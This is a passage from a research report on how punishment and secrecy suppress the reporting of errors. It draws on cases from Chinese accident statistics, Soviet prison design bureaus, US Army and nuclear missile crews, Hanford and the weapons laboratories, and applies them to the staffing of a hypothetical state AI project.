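Liu (2023), in *Where Are the Missing Dead?*, examined what made it possible to hide deaths. Liu used 13,350 fatal accidents reported between July 2000 and December 2005 to compare changes in provinces subject to the death cap with changes in other provinces. The cap reduced reported deaths by 33.8 percent and reported accidents by 29.4 percent, but the whole decline came from sectors where officials could not monitor each other's reports. When Liu estimated the effect on road deaths separately, reported road deaths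 did not change significantly, while reported deaths in all other sectors fell by about 42 percent.

Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing the claim that punishment and secrecy reinforce each other. The same penalty had different effects depending on whether someone else could check the figures. The officials' position resembled that of a manager who is the only link between a secret laboratory and its government, although the officials did not rely on classification rules.

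The finding is less certain than the headline figure suggests. Mining and factories may really have become safer while roads did not. When Liu analyzed the data by month instead of by year, the overall effect almost disappeared, and the decline outside road traffic shrank to about 16 percent and was no longer clearly significant. Liu suggests missing data may be responsible. The accident records were also incomplete. In 2005, the only year covered by both datasets, they showed fewer deaths in every province than Fisman and Wang's data.

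Government ties may suppress safety information even when officials have no safety target to meet. Fisman and Wang, in *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections*, found that workers at politically connected Chinese firms died at two to three times the rate of workers at unconnected firms. Connected firms had fewer reported major safety violations in years without deaths, but the same rate as unconnected firms in years with fatal accidents. This suggests that inspectors overlooked problems at connected firms until someone died, though these firms may differ from others in ways the study could not measure. The link between connections and deaths was weaker where regulators had to meet safety targets to be promoted. Targets may therefore make regulators stricter, but they may also tempt officials to falsify results.

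### Secrecy backed by punishment

Direct tests of secrecy are rarer. One of the most revealing began in 1947, when Stalin unexpectedly increased the penalties for careless disclosure of state secrets. Spies already faced the harshest punishments, so the new law mainly threatened ordinary officials who revealed secrets by accident. Harrison used the labor camp administration's correspondence to study how officials responded.

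The camps' names and locations were secret, but a camp's commandant still had to order food and equipment, arrange railway deliveries and use an account at the State Bank. He had to tell somebody that the camp existed to do any of this, and under the new law he could go to prison for telling them.

Commandants protected themselves by writing to their superiors, who then shared responsibility for the problem. More senior officials protected themselves by ordering consultations and setting up working groups. Over years of discussion, they identified several solutions but adopted none. The camps slowed down but kept operating through improvised workarounds. In March 1948 the government issued instructions for handling "secret" and "top secret" documents. It classified the instructions as top secret, so officials cleared only for secret papers could not read the rules they would be punished for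 breaking.

In this case, officials noticed the problem, wrote it down and passed it upward. The reporting chain failed when someone had to act, because any official who approved a solution might share the blame for it. A state AI project that counted only how many concerns reached senior managers could miss this kind of failure.

The evidence has clear limits. The law applied throughout the country at once, so there was no unaffected group to compare with the camps. It also made secrecy stricter by increasing the threat of punishment, so the effects of secrecy and punishment can't be separated. Harrison drew on letters, which preserve complaints well but may miss problems that officials settled in conversation. The commandants were also complaining about an obstacle that someone else had created, and they might have been much less forthcoming about their own mistakes.

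Secrecy can take up a great deal of time even when nobody panics. Tracking files made up at least a third of the KGB's archive in Lithuania from 1954 to 1982, about ten times Harrison's estimate of the comparable burden of American secrecy in 2010. There were so many because the Soviet system followed every secret document from its creation to its destruction or storage. The inventories and receipts this produced were also secret, so officials had to track them too.

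Other offices may have differed, and he cautions that the KGB may not have archived a representative sample of its papers and that the number of documents may not reflect how officers spent their time. Even so, engineers who have to account for documents have less time to read test logs.

Secrecy also gave officials a way to avoid checks. In the 1930s, civilian ministries hid illegal payments from auditors by labeling the funds "secret". Defense factories used secrecy to withhold production costs from their customer, the defense ministry, which had a legal right to prices based on those costs. Harrison's archival cases show that a security label can block the independent audits that would otherwise reveal unreported errors, though they can't show how common the practice was.

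The economist Daniel Gross studied a milder form of secrecy in *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy* (2019). During the Second World War, the US Patent Office placed secrecy orders on more than 11,000 patent applications, barring the inventors from disclosing their work. It lifted nearly all of the orders when the war ended. Gross found that inventors turned away from the affected fields, and that follow-on inventions were fewer and came later.

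This is better evidence about secrecy than the Soviet law, because the inventors were otherwise free. But the Patent Office chose inventions for secrecy based on their military importance, and demand for them might have changed after the war even without secrecy. Gross also measured invention, not safety. The results are relevant to error correction because outsiders who can't see a design can't build on it or find its flaws. How much it matters that outsiders can't find flaws will depend on how many capable reviewers remain inside the secret program.

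### Which steps the studies test

Most of these studies examine the same step of the six-step reporting chain, the decision to tell someone, which is the easiest to count.

| Step | Closest evidence | Open question for secret research |
|---|---|---|
| **Notice** | Chart reviews by Edmondson's investigators found errors alongside those staff reported | Can compartmentalized staff recognize an error? |
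| **Record** | Accounts became fuller in Dekker and Laursen's organization | Do staff write less when a record could lead to prosecution? |
| **Tell** | Reports rose in Denmark after immunity | Does immunity work when few others could discover the error? |
| **Pass upward** | Reported deaths fell where Liu found no peer monitoring | Does a second classified route prevent this? |
| **Act** | Denmark's runway campaign; the stalled Soviet working groups | Do leaders act without pressure from outside? |
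| **Share** | NASA's aviation warnings; Gross's wartime patents | Can a warning reach teams without clearance? |

The evidence that protection increases reporting is fairly strong, because findings from hospitals, a private organization and Danish aviation all support it despite their different weaknesses. The evidence that secrecy makes punishment more harmful is much weaker and comes largely from China's accident figures. None of these studies examined scientists doing classified research under threat of prison.

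A government could fill part of this gap without threatening anyone. A classified laboratory could introduce immunity for some randomly chosen teams several months before the others, plant the same harmless faults in every team's work, and compare how many faults each group found, reported and fixed. Outsiders would have more reason to trust the results if the government committed before the trial began to publishing them.

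## Surveys and inspections of military and nuclear workplaces

Researchers and government inspectors have asked soldiers, missile crews and weapons scientists how honestly people report problems. The people questioned mostly feared damage to their careers, so their answers are better evidence about the milder forms of state control than about conscription or prison.

### Routine false reports in the Army

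Wong and Gerras (2015), in *Lying to Ourselves*, concluded that US Army officers lie in the course of their routine duties. The two retired officers, who taught at the Army War College, held discussions with scores of officers and some civilians, including captains and majors at Army bases, Pentagon staff, and former battalion and brigade commanders. They did not draw a random sample or count how many people admitted to lying, so their study is better evidence of how false reporting works than of how common it is.

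The main cause was an impossible workload. A 2002 War College study found that company commanders had to fit 297 days of mandatory training into 256 available days. They could seldom admit to skipping any of it, so they reported that they had done it all. One captain said a nine-man squad would have its smartest member take an online course for everyone, so that each man had a certificate. Another captain reported for months that 90 percent of the unit's vehicles were ready, while expecting them all to break down if they had to move.

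The people receiving these reports often knew they were false. Pentagon staff said they did not trust the figures, and one admitted sending inaccurate data while serving in a unit. In the earlier model, this means the penalty for being caught, h, was close to zero, because the recipients preferred a false report to an honest admission. More inspections would do little to deter false reporting, since those caught would still face almost no penalty.

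Officers said they reported accurately when it mattered, such as when calling for a medical evacuation, but they disagreed about what mattered. Some thought a unit could quietly deal with an accidental weapon discharge, while others considered it a serious breach that leaders had to report. One senior officer said that people did not report contact with the enemy because each report required a PowerPoint "storyboard". A captain falsified a lieutenant's distance from an explosion because an accurate report might have led to the lieutenant's evacuation for a possible brain injury and left the platoon without a leader.

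Secrecy explains little of the false reporting, since most of it concerned training, vehicles and equipment and went to people entitled to the truth. War College researchers called inaccurate reporting "rampant" in 1970, when the Army still drafted soldiers, and Wong and Gerras found it again in an all-volunteer force, so it does not depend on conscription. Neither finding shows whether the draft made it worse.

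Fear played a part, mostly fear of looking worse than other officers. A commander who truthfully reported 85 percent compliance would stand out if everyone else claimed 100, at a time when the Army was shrinking. Wong and Gerras recommended imposing fewer requirements, accepting reports of 85 percent, and checking minor matters by sampling or audit instead of relying on an officer's signature. An AI project that responds to every incident with another mandatory check runs the same risk, because engineers may start certifying checks they have not done.

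### Perfect scores at Malmstrom

Fear of punishment was more prominent at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, where officers operate nuclear missiles. They took monthly tests with a pass mark of 90 percent, but some commanders based promotions on scores alone, so officers felt they needed 100. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Defense Department Press Briefing by Senior Air Force Officials* (2014), four officers were at the center of a ring that shared test material by phone, and the cheating may have run from November 2011 to November 2013. The investigation grew to include 100 officers and cleared nine of them. Some of the others had not cheated but had known about the cheating and said nothing. Wong and Gerras note that the scandal involved nearly half of the base's launch officers.

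Lieutenant General Stephen Wilson, who commanded the Air Force's nuclear forces, said that none of the officers had needed to cheat to pass. He described a "marked fear of failure" that stopped crews from identifying and correcting their weaknesses. Air Force Secretary Deborah Lee James had heard much the same on visits to missile bases, and spoke of a "climate of undue stress and fear", according to Garamone's *Air Force officials address systemic problems in ICBM force*. Lieutenant General James Holmes, who led the inquiry, called the demand for "zero defect" performance unrealistic, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Air Force seeks less perfection in its nuclear missile corps*.

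Fear was only one cause of the cheating. The Washington Examiner's *Nuke test cheating linked to flawed leadership* reports that the inquiry found leaders had pressed for high scores "while tacitly condoning" acts that helped weaker crew members. Cheating could therefore feel like loyalty to a colleague. Whatever the motive, commanders could not tell from perfect scores who needed more training.

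Secrecy laws also failed to deter some officers, who apparently would rather take a small risk of prosecution than risk an imperfect score every month. One text message included a photograph of a classified test answer, and criminal investigators were still handling eight cases of mishandled classified information in March 2014.

The Air Force removed nine commanders for poor oversight and accepted the wing commander's resignation, although none of them had taken part in the cheating. This gave other commanders a reason to watch their crews more closely, but also to keep quiet about any cheating they found. Wilson also promised to put less weight on classroom scores and more on performance in the field, which would reduce the incentive to cheat.

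### Suppressed dissent at Hanford

The Hanford site in Washington State holds large tanks of radioactive waste from making plutonium for weapons. The Energy Department hired the construction firm Bechtel to build a plant to treat the waste. In 2010 Walter Tamosaitis, an engineering manager removed from the project, complained to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, a federal oversight agency. The board interviewed 45 witnesses and examined more than 30,000 pages of documents. Its Recommendation 2011-1, *Safety Culture at the Waste Treatment and Immobilization Plant* (2011), concluded that managers discouraged technical dissent, especially when it threatened the schedule or budget.

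One example concerned how fast radioactive particles would settle out of the air after an accident. Particles that settle more slowly travel farther, so more of them could reach the public. The project's safety calculations used a settling speed of 1.0 centimeter per second, but in July 2009 a Bechtel study concluded that the right figure for Hanford was 0.1 to 0.3. Two senior department officials testified that nobody had shared the study with them. In autumn 2010 the department hired a consultant, who arrived at the same range.

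It is less clear who was responsible. A nuclear safety expert testified that the department already knew about the study when the board held a public hearing in October 2010. The expert had declined to defend the 1.0 figure at that hearing, and several witnesses confirmed that senior department managers rebuked the expert afterward.

In another case, an August 2010 report warned the project that plutonium particles in the waste might be larger than the safety analysis assumed. The project did not review the report until February 2011. Its initial conclusion was that it might no longer be able to rule out an accidental nuclear chain reaction. Protecting people who file reports would not have been enough to prevent this delay.

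The board published its recommendation, which contained nothing classified, and witnesses mostly described pressure over costs and deadlines. So threats to people's careers can suppress safety information even when secrecy plays little part. But the board was following up a complaint and did not survey a representative sample, so its evidence can't show what share of the staff were afraid.

The department accepted the recommendation within three weeks. The board then asked what it had accepted, and the department did not send an implementation plan until late December (Department of Energy, 2011). The department also looked for similar problems elsewhere. Its *Rec. 2011-1 Safety Culture at the Waste Treatment and Immobilization Plant* lists an independent assessment of another waste plant in 2013, and in 2014 the department sent the board a self-assessment by Y-12, a nuclear weapons plant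 in Tennessee. ExchangeMonitor's *DNFSB Closes Hanford Waste Treatment Plant Safety Recommendation* (2019) reported that the board closed the matter in July 2019 because the department had "adequately addressed the underlying causes". This was the board's judgment of the department's response, not a measurement of whether staff had become more candid.

### Why official surveys can miss fear

People who are afraid to report a problem may also be afraid to admit it to a surveyor. The Energy Department's own safety office had reviewed the Hanford project and found that some staff feared retaliation but most did not. But managers had escorted staff to their interviews, and evidence from the board, which took sworn testimony in closed hearings, indicated that involving managers could discourage people from raising concerns. The safety office therefore probably underestimated how many people were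 afraid.

A survey of more than 20,000 people in the Army found that 93 percent believed the Army's values, which include honor and integrity, closely matched their own. Wong and Gerras heard similar assurances at the start of their discussions with officers. Hints of false reporting usually emerged after about 20 minutes, and once officers had admitted to it, they spoke more freely. A short questionnaire would probably have recorded only the assurances.

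Inspections can also miss dishonesty because inspectors are checking other things. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, inspectors who visited Malmstrom in October 2013 found "zero errors or deficiencies", though investigators later found that cheating had continued into the following month. The inspectors were checking how crews handled nuclear weapons and may well have been right about that. Investigators discovered the cheating only by chance, when a drug inquiry led them to search officers' phones.

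The Air Force then said it had found no evidence of cheating at its other missile bases. It had asked every crew member there to disclose any information that might disqualify them from nuclear duty. When a reporter asked whether Holmes had asked people directly if they had cheated, Wilson replied that Holmes had put "specific questions" to focus groups. A confession could have ended an officer's career, so the lack of confessions is weak evidence that nobody cheated.

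### Secrecy and paperwork at the weapons laboratories

The Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia laboratories maintain the US nuclear stockpile. Their scientists resemble the likely staff of a state AI project more closely than soldiers do, because they do classified research but can resign. Contractors run the laboratories for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Energy Department.

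The National Research Council's *Managing for High-Quality Science and Engineering at the NNSA National Security Laboratories* described the relationship between the laboratories and the NNSA as broken. Its expert committee heard from 100 employees during site visits. The committee also held public sessions at Los Alamos and Livermore without managers present, but only 10 people spoke at them.

The committee attributed much of the trouble to a loss of trust. After failures in safety, security and business practices at Los Alamos, the NNSA imposed closer checks, which spread to the other two laboratories. Staff at all three said that purchasing rules, safety checks and certifications had made experiments harder to run. One Livermore employee avoided some difficult research because of the "unfunded hoops" it involved.

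This matters for finding errors because the United States stopped nuclear explosion tests in 1992, and the laboratories now rely heavily on computer models that they need smaller experiments to check. Rules meant to make experiments safer can therefore leave errors in the models undetected, even when no one is hiding anything. But the evidence is mainly what staff told the committee, not counts of canceled experiments. Even managers often could not say where the burdensome rules had come from.

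A second committee's report, the National Research Council's *The Quality of Science and Engineering at the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2013), found the laboratories' basic science excellent. But it also reported complaints that accounting rules made it hard to discuss a problem with a colleague, because the colleague needed authorization to charge for the time. The government had also restricted travel to scientific conferences after a spending scandal at another agency. These rules had no security purpose, but they added to the isolation that classification already imposed on the scientists.

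The first committee thought safety and security had improved enough to no longer need special attention. The watchdog group POGO was more skeptical when a later commission called for lighter oversight. POGO's *Energy Lab Commission Appeals for More Trust, Less Oversight* pointed out that the three weapons laboratories had accounted for two-thirds of the financial penalties across the department's laboratories over 20 years. These three laboratories do unusually hazardous work, so their share of the penalties does not prove that they were more careless, but it is a good reason not to rely on trust alone.

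By 2019 morale had largely recovered. For the National Academies' *Report 4 on Tracking and Assessing Governance and Management Reform* (2020), panel members spoke with more than 90 researchers, almost all of whom felt overworked. Some spent up to 20 percent of their time on tasks that administrative staff could have done more cheaply. Laboratory leaders gave a more positive account and did not seem to know how stressed their staff were. Fear probably does not explain this gap, since researchers described these problems readily when the panel asked, although complaining about workload is safer than admitting an error. The National Academies' *Governance and Management of the Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2020) cites a survey in which morale at the NNSA improved between 2015 and 2019, but the survey covered federal employees, not the contractors' scientists.

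These reviews can't isolate the effect of secrecy, because they did not systematically compare people doing classified and unclassified work at the same laboratory. They show, however, that secrecy can coexist with serious criticism. The National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015) described peer review at the three laboratories as generally "healthy and robust". Los Alamos and Livermore design warheads independently, so each has cleared experts who can challenge the other's work in detail.

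Rival laboratories can check each other's work only if they are allowed to review it. In a competition to design a replacement warhead, the laboratories' experts had no chance to critique each other's ideas before the final designs went to the NNSA. The committee concluded that this made the competition less valuable. A government that merged its AI developers would risk losing this kind of check altogether, unless it kept at least two independent teams and gave each access to the other's work.

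## Case histories of science done by prisoners and threatened scientists

American weapons scientists can resign, but Stalin's government and a few others used scientists who could not, and who risked prison or death if they failed. Some of them produced excellent weapons, so fear does not ruin all technical work. Their histories are more useful as evidence of which problems frightened people still report and which they keep to themselves.

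### How a prison design bureau worked

The Soviet secret police began treating engineers as suspects in the late 1920s. The usual charge was "wrecking", or deliberate damage to industry, and an honest mistake could look much like it. Engelsberg Ideas' *Russia's century of scientific autarky* reports that police arrested 53 specialists before the Shakhty trial, one of the first Soviet show trials. Twenty confessed, 11 received death sentences, and the state executed five.

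The police soon put the people they arrested to work. In 1931 and 1932, prisoners at a Leningrad bureau designed buildings that included the secret police's own headquarters, according to the Saint Petersburg Encyclopaedia. Lateral Magazine's *Science in the Sharashki* dates the idea to 1937, when specialists awaiting sentence offered to design weapons if they could avoid hard labor in Siberia. Prisoners may well have made such an offer, but the arrangement already existed by then.

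The Soviet police sometimes arrested people because the state needed their labor. *From Bounded to Juxtapositional* (David-Fox, 2016) summarizes the historian Asif Siddiqi's 2015 archival article on the sharashkas, *Scientists and Specialists in the Gulag*. According to that summary, officials believed that forced labor cost almost nothing, which led the police to target people in useful professions. For example, the police "recruited" geologists for mining work by arresting them.

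Officials also picked specialists out of ordinary camps. Leonid Kerber, who later wrote a memoir of Andrei Tupolev's prison bureau, received an eight-year sentence in 1938 for sabotage and criminal agitation. The Iofe Center's *Kerber Leonid Lvovich* records that he was in a camp in the Arkhangelsk region until early 1940, when the police moved him to the bureau, TsKB-29, in Moscow. VVS Air War's *Aviation design in the Gulag and the development of the Tu-2* (2016) describes the bureau's first site, at Bolshevo outside the city, as a barracks, a kitchen and a building with desks and drawing equipment.

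Life in a sharashka was far better than in a camp. Lev Kopelev, a writer who was imprisoned in one, described how guards first beat a man until he felt he was nothing. In the sharashka, staff then addressed him politely, fed him better than many free citizens ate, and gave him a mattress and a sheet. Everyone there knew what being sent back to a camp would mean.

The greatest reward was release. Kerber was freed in May 1941 and stayed at the bureau as a civilian employee. According to the Iofe Center, the artillery designer Mikhail Tsirulnikov, sentenced to eight years in 1939, was also released early and became chief designer at an arms factory. If good results could earn a prisoner his freedom, reporting a flaw that delayed the project might also delay his release.

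### What Tupolev's engineers could say

Kerber's memoir describes how Tupolev, then a prisoner, won an argument with Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police. Beria wanted a four-engine dive bomber. Tupolev thought an aircraft that large would make a poor dive bomber and proposed a fast twin-engine one instead. Beria was furious but took the question to Stalin, who let Tupolev build the smaller aircraft first. It became the Tu-2, which served in the Second World War.

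So a prisoner could tell Beria, the head of the secret police, that his idea was bad, but this prisoner was the country's most famous aircraft designer, and others may not have been able to do the same. Beria had some reason to listen, because he would have had to explain a useless bomber to Stalin. Admitting one's own mistake was more dangerous, because a man already convicted of sabotage who confessed to a faulty calculation was supplying evidence for a second charge.

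The memoir is the best inside account of the bureau, but Kerber admired Tupolev, later became one of his deputies, and wrote decades afterward. Such an account can record a memorable argument but would miss the errors that engineers successfully hid.

The aircraft were real. HistoryNet's review of the memoir credits Tupolev's team of 150 specialists with both the Tu-2 and the Pe-2, although another prisoner, Vladimir Petlyakov, led the work on the Pe-2. Soviet factories built more than 11,000 Pe-2s. Lateral Magazine cites a secret police report that listed 20 weapons projects by prisoners, 12 of which had gone into mass production, and calls that share extraordinarily high. But the police were listing completed projects, and a success rate can't be calculated without knowing how many others were abandoned.

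Petlyakov died in January 1942, when a Pe-2 carrying him caught fire and crashed. Hasty wartime production, rather than a faulty design, may have caused the crash. But a successful test flight shows only that one aircraft worked on one day, and some dangers appear only after factories have built hundreds.

### Silence about hunger

The camps had medical laboratories as well as design bureaus. Golfo Alexopoulos's *Medical Research in Stalin's Gulag* (2016) uses newly declassified archives to examine the research that prisoners conducted and underwent. The researchers had to produce work that suited camp administrators. They studied dead and dying patients without mentioning the mass starvation and forced labor around them, and often repeated official myths about disease and faked illness.

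These researchers were in a very different position from the aircraft designers. Beria had some use for an engineer's warning, because a bomber that would not fly was a problem for him, but a doctor who reported that prisoners were starving was accusing the administrator who read the report. Reporting could also fail at the early steps without anyone falsifying a measurement, because a researcher could describe a patient's symptoms accurately and omit their cause.

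The camps' death rates were misleading for a related reason. David-Fox reports Alexopoulos's finding that camps released many prisoners who were close to death, which lowered recorded mortality. Chinese officials who had to keep deaths below a ceiling had a similar motive to change the count.

A few researchers challenged the camp system in their work, some of them openly. Alexopoulos fairly calls them courageous, but few people will report problems in a safety system if doing so takes that much courage.

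### The atomic bomb under Beria

After the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, Stalin made the Soviet atomic bomb an urgent priority and put Beria in charge. Most of the leading physicists were not prisoners, but they had seen colleagues arrested and knew they might be punished if they failed. A story later circulated that Beria had based the honors for the first test on a list of the punishments he would have imposed if the test had failed. Those he would have shot became Heroes of Socialist Labor, and those who would have received long prison terms got the Order of Lenin. The story may be invented, but the physicists evidently found it believable.

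Yuli Khariton, the chief weapon designer, wrote the specification for the first Soviet bomb in 1946. Soviet spies had obtained the design of Fat Man, the American bomb dropped on Nagasaki, and the Presidential Library's *The first Soviet atom bomb was tested* notes that the Soviet bomb closely resembled it. Before the test on August 29, 1949, Khariton's group had designed a bomb of their own that weighed about half as much and was about twice as powerful, but they did not test it until 1951.

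Khariton later defended the choice to copy the American design, saying that it was known to work and that relations with the United States were too tense to risk a failure. A free team facing the same deadline might have done the same, so the copying is not clear evidence that fear did harm. But the penalties for failure gave Khariton's group an extra reason to prefer a proven design, and to delay their improved one until a success protected them.

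Soviet physicists could argue more freely than their fear would suggest. In 1948 Stalin backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, whose theories nearly destroyed Soviet genetics. Officials planned a physics conference for 1949 at which relativity and quantum mechanics might have come under similar attack as "idealist", but it never took place. In a well-known account, Igor Kurchatov, the bomb project's scientific director, told Beria that anyone who rejected those theories would have to give up the bomb. Historians are not sure that this conversation settled the matter. *Stalin's scientists* (Siddiqi, 2014), a review of a collection of biographies, reports more generally that work on the bomb often shielded top physicists from persecution, and that they kept a modest democratic culture inside the Academy of Sciences.

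Soviet leaders protected their atomic scientists but did not fully trust them. Kurchatov's notes on a January 1946 meeting with Stalin record misgivings about whether four senior physicists were working for the good of the country. At the same meeting, Kurchatov was told to write down everything he needed to speed up the work, so he could report shortages without criticizing the people above him. Beria also checked his scientists by giving similar tasks to separate groups and comparing the answers, which made errors harder to hide.

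The physicist Pyotr Kapitza tested how far criticism could go. In 1934 the Soviet government stopped him from returning to his laboratory in Cambridge, but it built him a new institute in Moscow and allowed him to write directly to Stalin. He did so freely, and when a factory neglected his machine for making liquid oxygen, he complained to the leadership for years. In 1943 Stalin responded by creating a government department for oxygen and putting Kapitza in charge. Its main plant opened the next year and soon made about a sixth of the country's liquid oxygen.

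In late 1945, Kapitza, a member of the committee directing the bomb project, complained that Beria was like a conductor who waves the baton without understanding the score. He proposed that no administrator's order should take effect without a scientist's signature, and asked to leave the project if nothing changed. Stalin let him go that December. Kapitza later lost his institute too, and his son told PBS that he spent seven years doing research in a makeshift laboratory in the country.

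Kapitza had been able to complain about a factory manager because Stalin also wanted the oxygen, but he could not safely complain about Beria, who ran the bomb project. His letters were also partly a bid for power, since he thought he could run the project better. He may have been wrong about how to run it, because he wanted to concentrate on one method, while the project pursued several at once, which gave it more ways to succeed. Project leaders need to hear dissent even when the dissenter is mistaken, but Stalin had reasons besides loyalty to Beria to reject Kapitza's advice.

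The prisoners who worked below the physicists had no influence. In The Moscow Times' *The Slaves Who Built the Soviet Atomic Bomb*, the scientist Zhores Medvedev argues that their labor may explain the speed of the project better than espionage does. He cites CIA documents that put about 60,000 convicts and some 25,000 captured soldiers at a single plutonium site. He also quotes Andrei Sakharov, who designed hydrogen bombs at the closed town of Arzamas-16, on what happened to builders who had finished their sentences. The authorities exiled them permanently to Magadan, in the far northeast, because they knew where the secret installations were.

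### German specialists who stopped having ideas

The Soviet Union also brought in about 3,000 German specialists between 1945 and 1947 to work on rockets, aircraft, optics and nuclear research. On one night in October 1946, the authorities put some 2,300 of them on trains with their families. In *Serving Two Dictators*, Mick traced their lives through Soviet archives and the specialists' memoirs. The specialists earned high salaries, but they could not change jobs or go home, and the authorities kept them apart from Soviet colleagues.

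At first many of them worked hard because they expected to return to Germany early if they finished their projects early. When they finished, they received bonuses and new targets. By 1947 and 1948, some rocket specialists on the island of Gorodomlia had begun to hold back ideas. After 1949 many leading scientists elsewhere refused new responsibilities, did only what was required and tried to become a burden to their employers.

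Helmut Gröttrup, who led the rocket group, refused to help develop an anti-aircraft system, and most of his group joined him. The authorities moved the more willing specialists to another laboratory, and those specialists got home several years after the last of the less willing ones. Their delayed return illustrates a problem in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, where a coerced worker has good reason not to become indispensable.

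Threats did have some effect. Closer supervision on Gorodomlia restored ordinary work discipline, and two men accused of leading a half-day strike received 25-year sentences. But 13 specialists at another institute who stayed away for a week after their contracts expired returned to work with one-year extensions and no punishment. Officials could see who was absent, but they could not tell whether a scientist was withholding ideas or had none. Mick concludes that high pay and privileges encouraged creativity better than fear did.

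The Germans elected representatives, quarreled with security officers and wrote to Stalin about their treatment, which forced factories to justify themselves. A manager who counted complaints could have thought the staff remarkably candid, even while they hid what they could do.

A citizen drafted into a national AI project might behave differently from the Germans, who had no patriotic reason to help the Soviet Union and could expect to be sent home if they became useless. Those who wrote memoirs also had reason to emphasize their resistance, since other Germans might blame them for arming Stalin. But Soviet officials independently reported the same decline in effort and initiative, so it is unlikely to be a later invention.

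Isolation made the German specialists less useful even when they were willing to work, because they lost touch with new research and their knowledge grew outdated. Leading scientists who had learned about recent Soviet work had to wait one to five years after their projects ended before they could leave. The rocket engineers who went to the United States with Wernher von Braun did much better, although Mick notes that in 1946 their colleagues in the Soviet zone of Germany had better working conditions. One important difference was that the Soviet authorities did not let the Germans build the rockets they designed, so they had fewer chances to discover their own mistakes.

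### Slave labor and the V-2

The same German rocket program had earlier used far more brutal coercion. After British bombers struck its research center at Peenemünde in 1943, the program moved production of the V-2 missile into the Mittelwerk, a factory in tunnels near Nordhausen. Prisoners from the Dora concentration camp built the missiles. Thousands died of exhaustion or were killed by SS guards. Mick notes that leading engineers visited regularly and saw the prisoners' suffering.

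The factory produced nearly 6,000 missiles, so terror did secure output, but it was less effective at ensuring quality. Many V-2s failed at launch or broke up before they reached the ground. Survivors described making poor welds and leaving connections loose, and the SS hanged large numbers of prisoners for alleged sabotage.

Nobody can say how many failures the prisoners caused. The V-2 was an immature design, and missiles built at Peenemünde had often failed too. Hunger, haste and lack of training would also have produced bad welds. The factory's managers faced the same uncertainty, and they could hang more people without learning which missiles were defective. If the penalty for sabotage is death and a defect looks like sabotage, a worker who finds a bad weld has a strong reason not to report or fix it, even if somebody else made it.

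### Iraq and the cross-national argument

Saddam Hussein's government used threats to try to make scientists build a nuclear weapon. In 1979 it arrested Hussain al-Shahristani, a nuclear scientist who refused to work on one. When his colleague Jafar Dhia Jafar protested, the government detained him too, for about 20 months. It released Jafar in 1981, after Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor, and he then led the secret program to enrich uranium. Shahristani kept refusing and remained in prison until he escaped in 1991.

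Iraq therefore got a capable director by imprisoning Jafar, though the Israeli attack may have given him his own reasons to take the job. The program still had not produced a bomb by the 1991 Gulf War, and international inspectors later found no sign that Iraq had made more than a few grams of weapons-usable material.

In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), the political scientist Jacques Hymans argues that authoritarian management slows nuclear programs, in Iraq and elsewhere, by undermining scientists' professional standards. Leaders interfere in technical choices and demand impossible deadlines, and scientists respond by protecting themselves. Hymans expects this especially in states with weak institutions, where little stops a ruler from meddling.

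Hymans counts seven countries that began dedicated nuclear weapons projects before 1970. All of them succeeded, after about seven years on average. Ten more began projects after 1970, but by 2012 only three had succeeded, after about 17 years on average. Technology had improved in the meantime, so Hymans concludes that the later programs were badly managed.

The figures could have other explanations. The later group faced the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, tighter export controls and more foreign pressure, and many of its members had weaker industries. One unusual case can also skew an average based on three successes. The early group included Stalin's Soviet Union and Mao's China, two of the most repressive states of the century.

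Hymans can answer the last objection, because his argument is about how leaders manage scientists, and a dictator may leave his scientists alone. In China, for example, Marshal Nie Rongzhen did much to shield weapons scientists from political campaigns. This defense is reasonable, but it would be stronger if researchers rated each program's management without knowing whether the program had succeeded.

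Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Unclear Physics* (2016), a study of Iraq and Libya, raises a different objection. She found that Iraq's leaders often supervised the program too little because they lacked the expertise and institutions to monitor it, so it could drift for years. If she is right, Iraq is poor evidence that meddling slows programs down. It still shows that a government can imprison its scientists and fail to find out how their work is going.

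### Shortage, espionage and talent

Several other things could explain the Soviet successes and failures. The simplest explanation for the aircraft is selection, since the imprisoned designers included people who were already accomplished. Tupolev was a leading designer when the police arrested him in 1937, and his ANT-25 had set a world distance record, as Russian Life's *Andrey Tupolev* notes. He and Kerber continued to design aircraft together after their release. Sergei Ilyushin, who was not a prisoner, produced the Il-2 attack aircraft, which Soviet factories built in far greater numbers than the Pe-2. Ilyushin also lived under Stalin, so this comparison can't measure the effect of fear in general, but it suggests that the state did not need to imprison its designers to get good aircraft.

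Espionage certainly helped the Soviets build the bomb. *The Khariton version*, by Khariton and Smirnov, rejects the claim that spies deserved the credit instead of physicists, though Khariton had an obvious interest in saying so. *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (Shamberg, 2001) credits several factors, including intelligence, strong prewar physics and the state's ability to concentrate hundreds of institutes and factories on one goal. American policymakers had assumed that the Soviets were about a decade away from a usable weapon, so a test after four years was remarkable whatever the explanation.

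Stolen American documents also made it easier to supervise frightened scientists. The physicists knew that at least one design worked, and Beria could check their answers against the American ones. An AI project that had stolen a rival's model might have a similar advantage, but a project in the lead could not check its work this way because no rival would have the answers yet.

The threatened physicists were also privileged. Kojevnikov's *Science as Co-Producer of Soviet Polity* reports that the Soviet government spent an unusually large share of its budget on research and gave scientists more prestige and influence than their Western colleagues had. Kapitza told the physicist Niels Bohr in 1936 that the state treated science like a beloved pet that it sometimes hurt through ignorance. Because the rewards and threats came together, the bomb's success can't show that the threats helped.

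Shortage explains some of the failures. Kapitza's factory neglected his machine because it had to meet a quota of standard products, and fear had little to do with it. Wartime haste could account for many defective aircraft and missiles, but it can't explain why well-paid German specialists stopped offering ideas in peacetime, or why camp doctors left starvation out of their research.

In the successful cases, Stalin and his scientists also agreed on what a bomber or a bomb had to do, and a test would soon show whether it worked. Under those conditions, even a harsh system could get a designer to correct a serious fault, as the earlier model of penalties predicted. The failures of candor involved things that no scheduled test would reveal, such as the cause of a patient's death, a weld deep inside a missile, or an idea that a scientist kept to himself.

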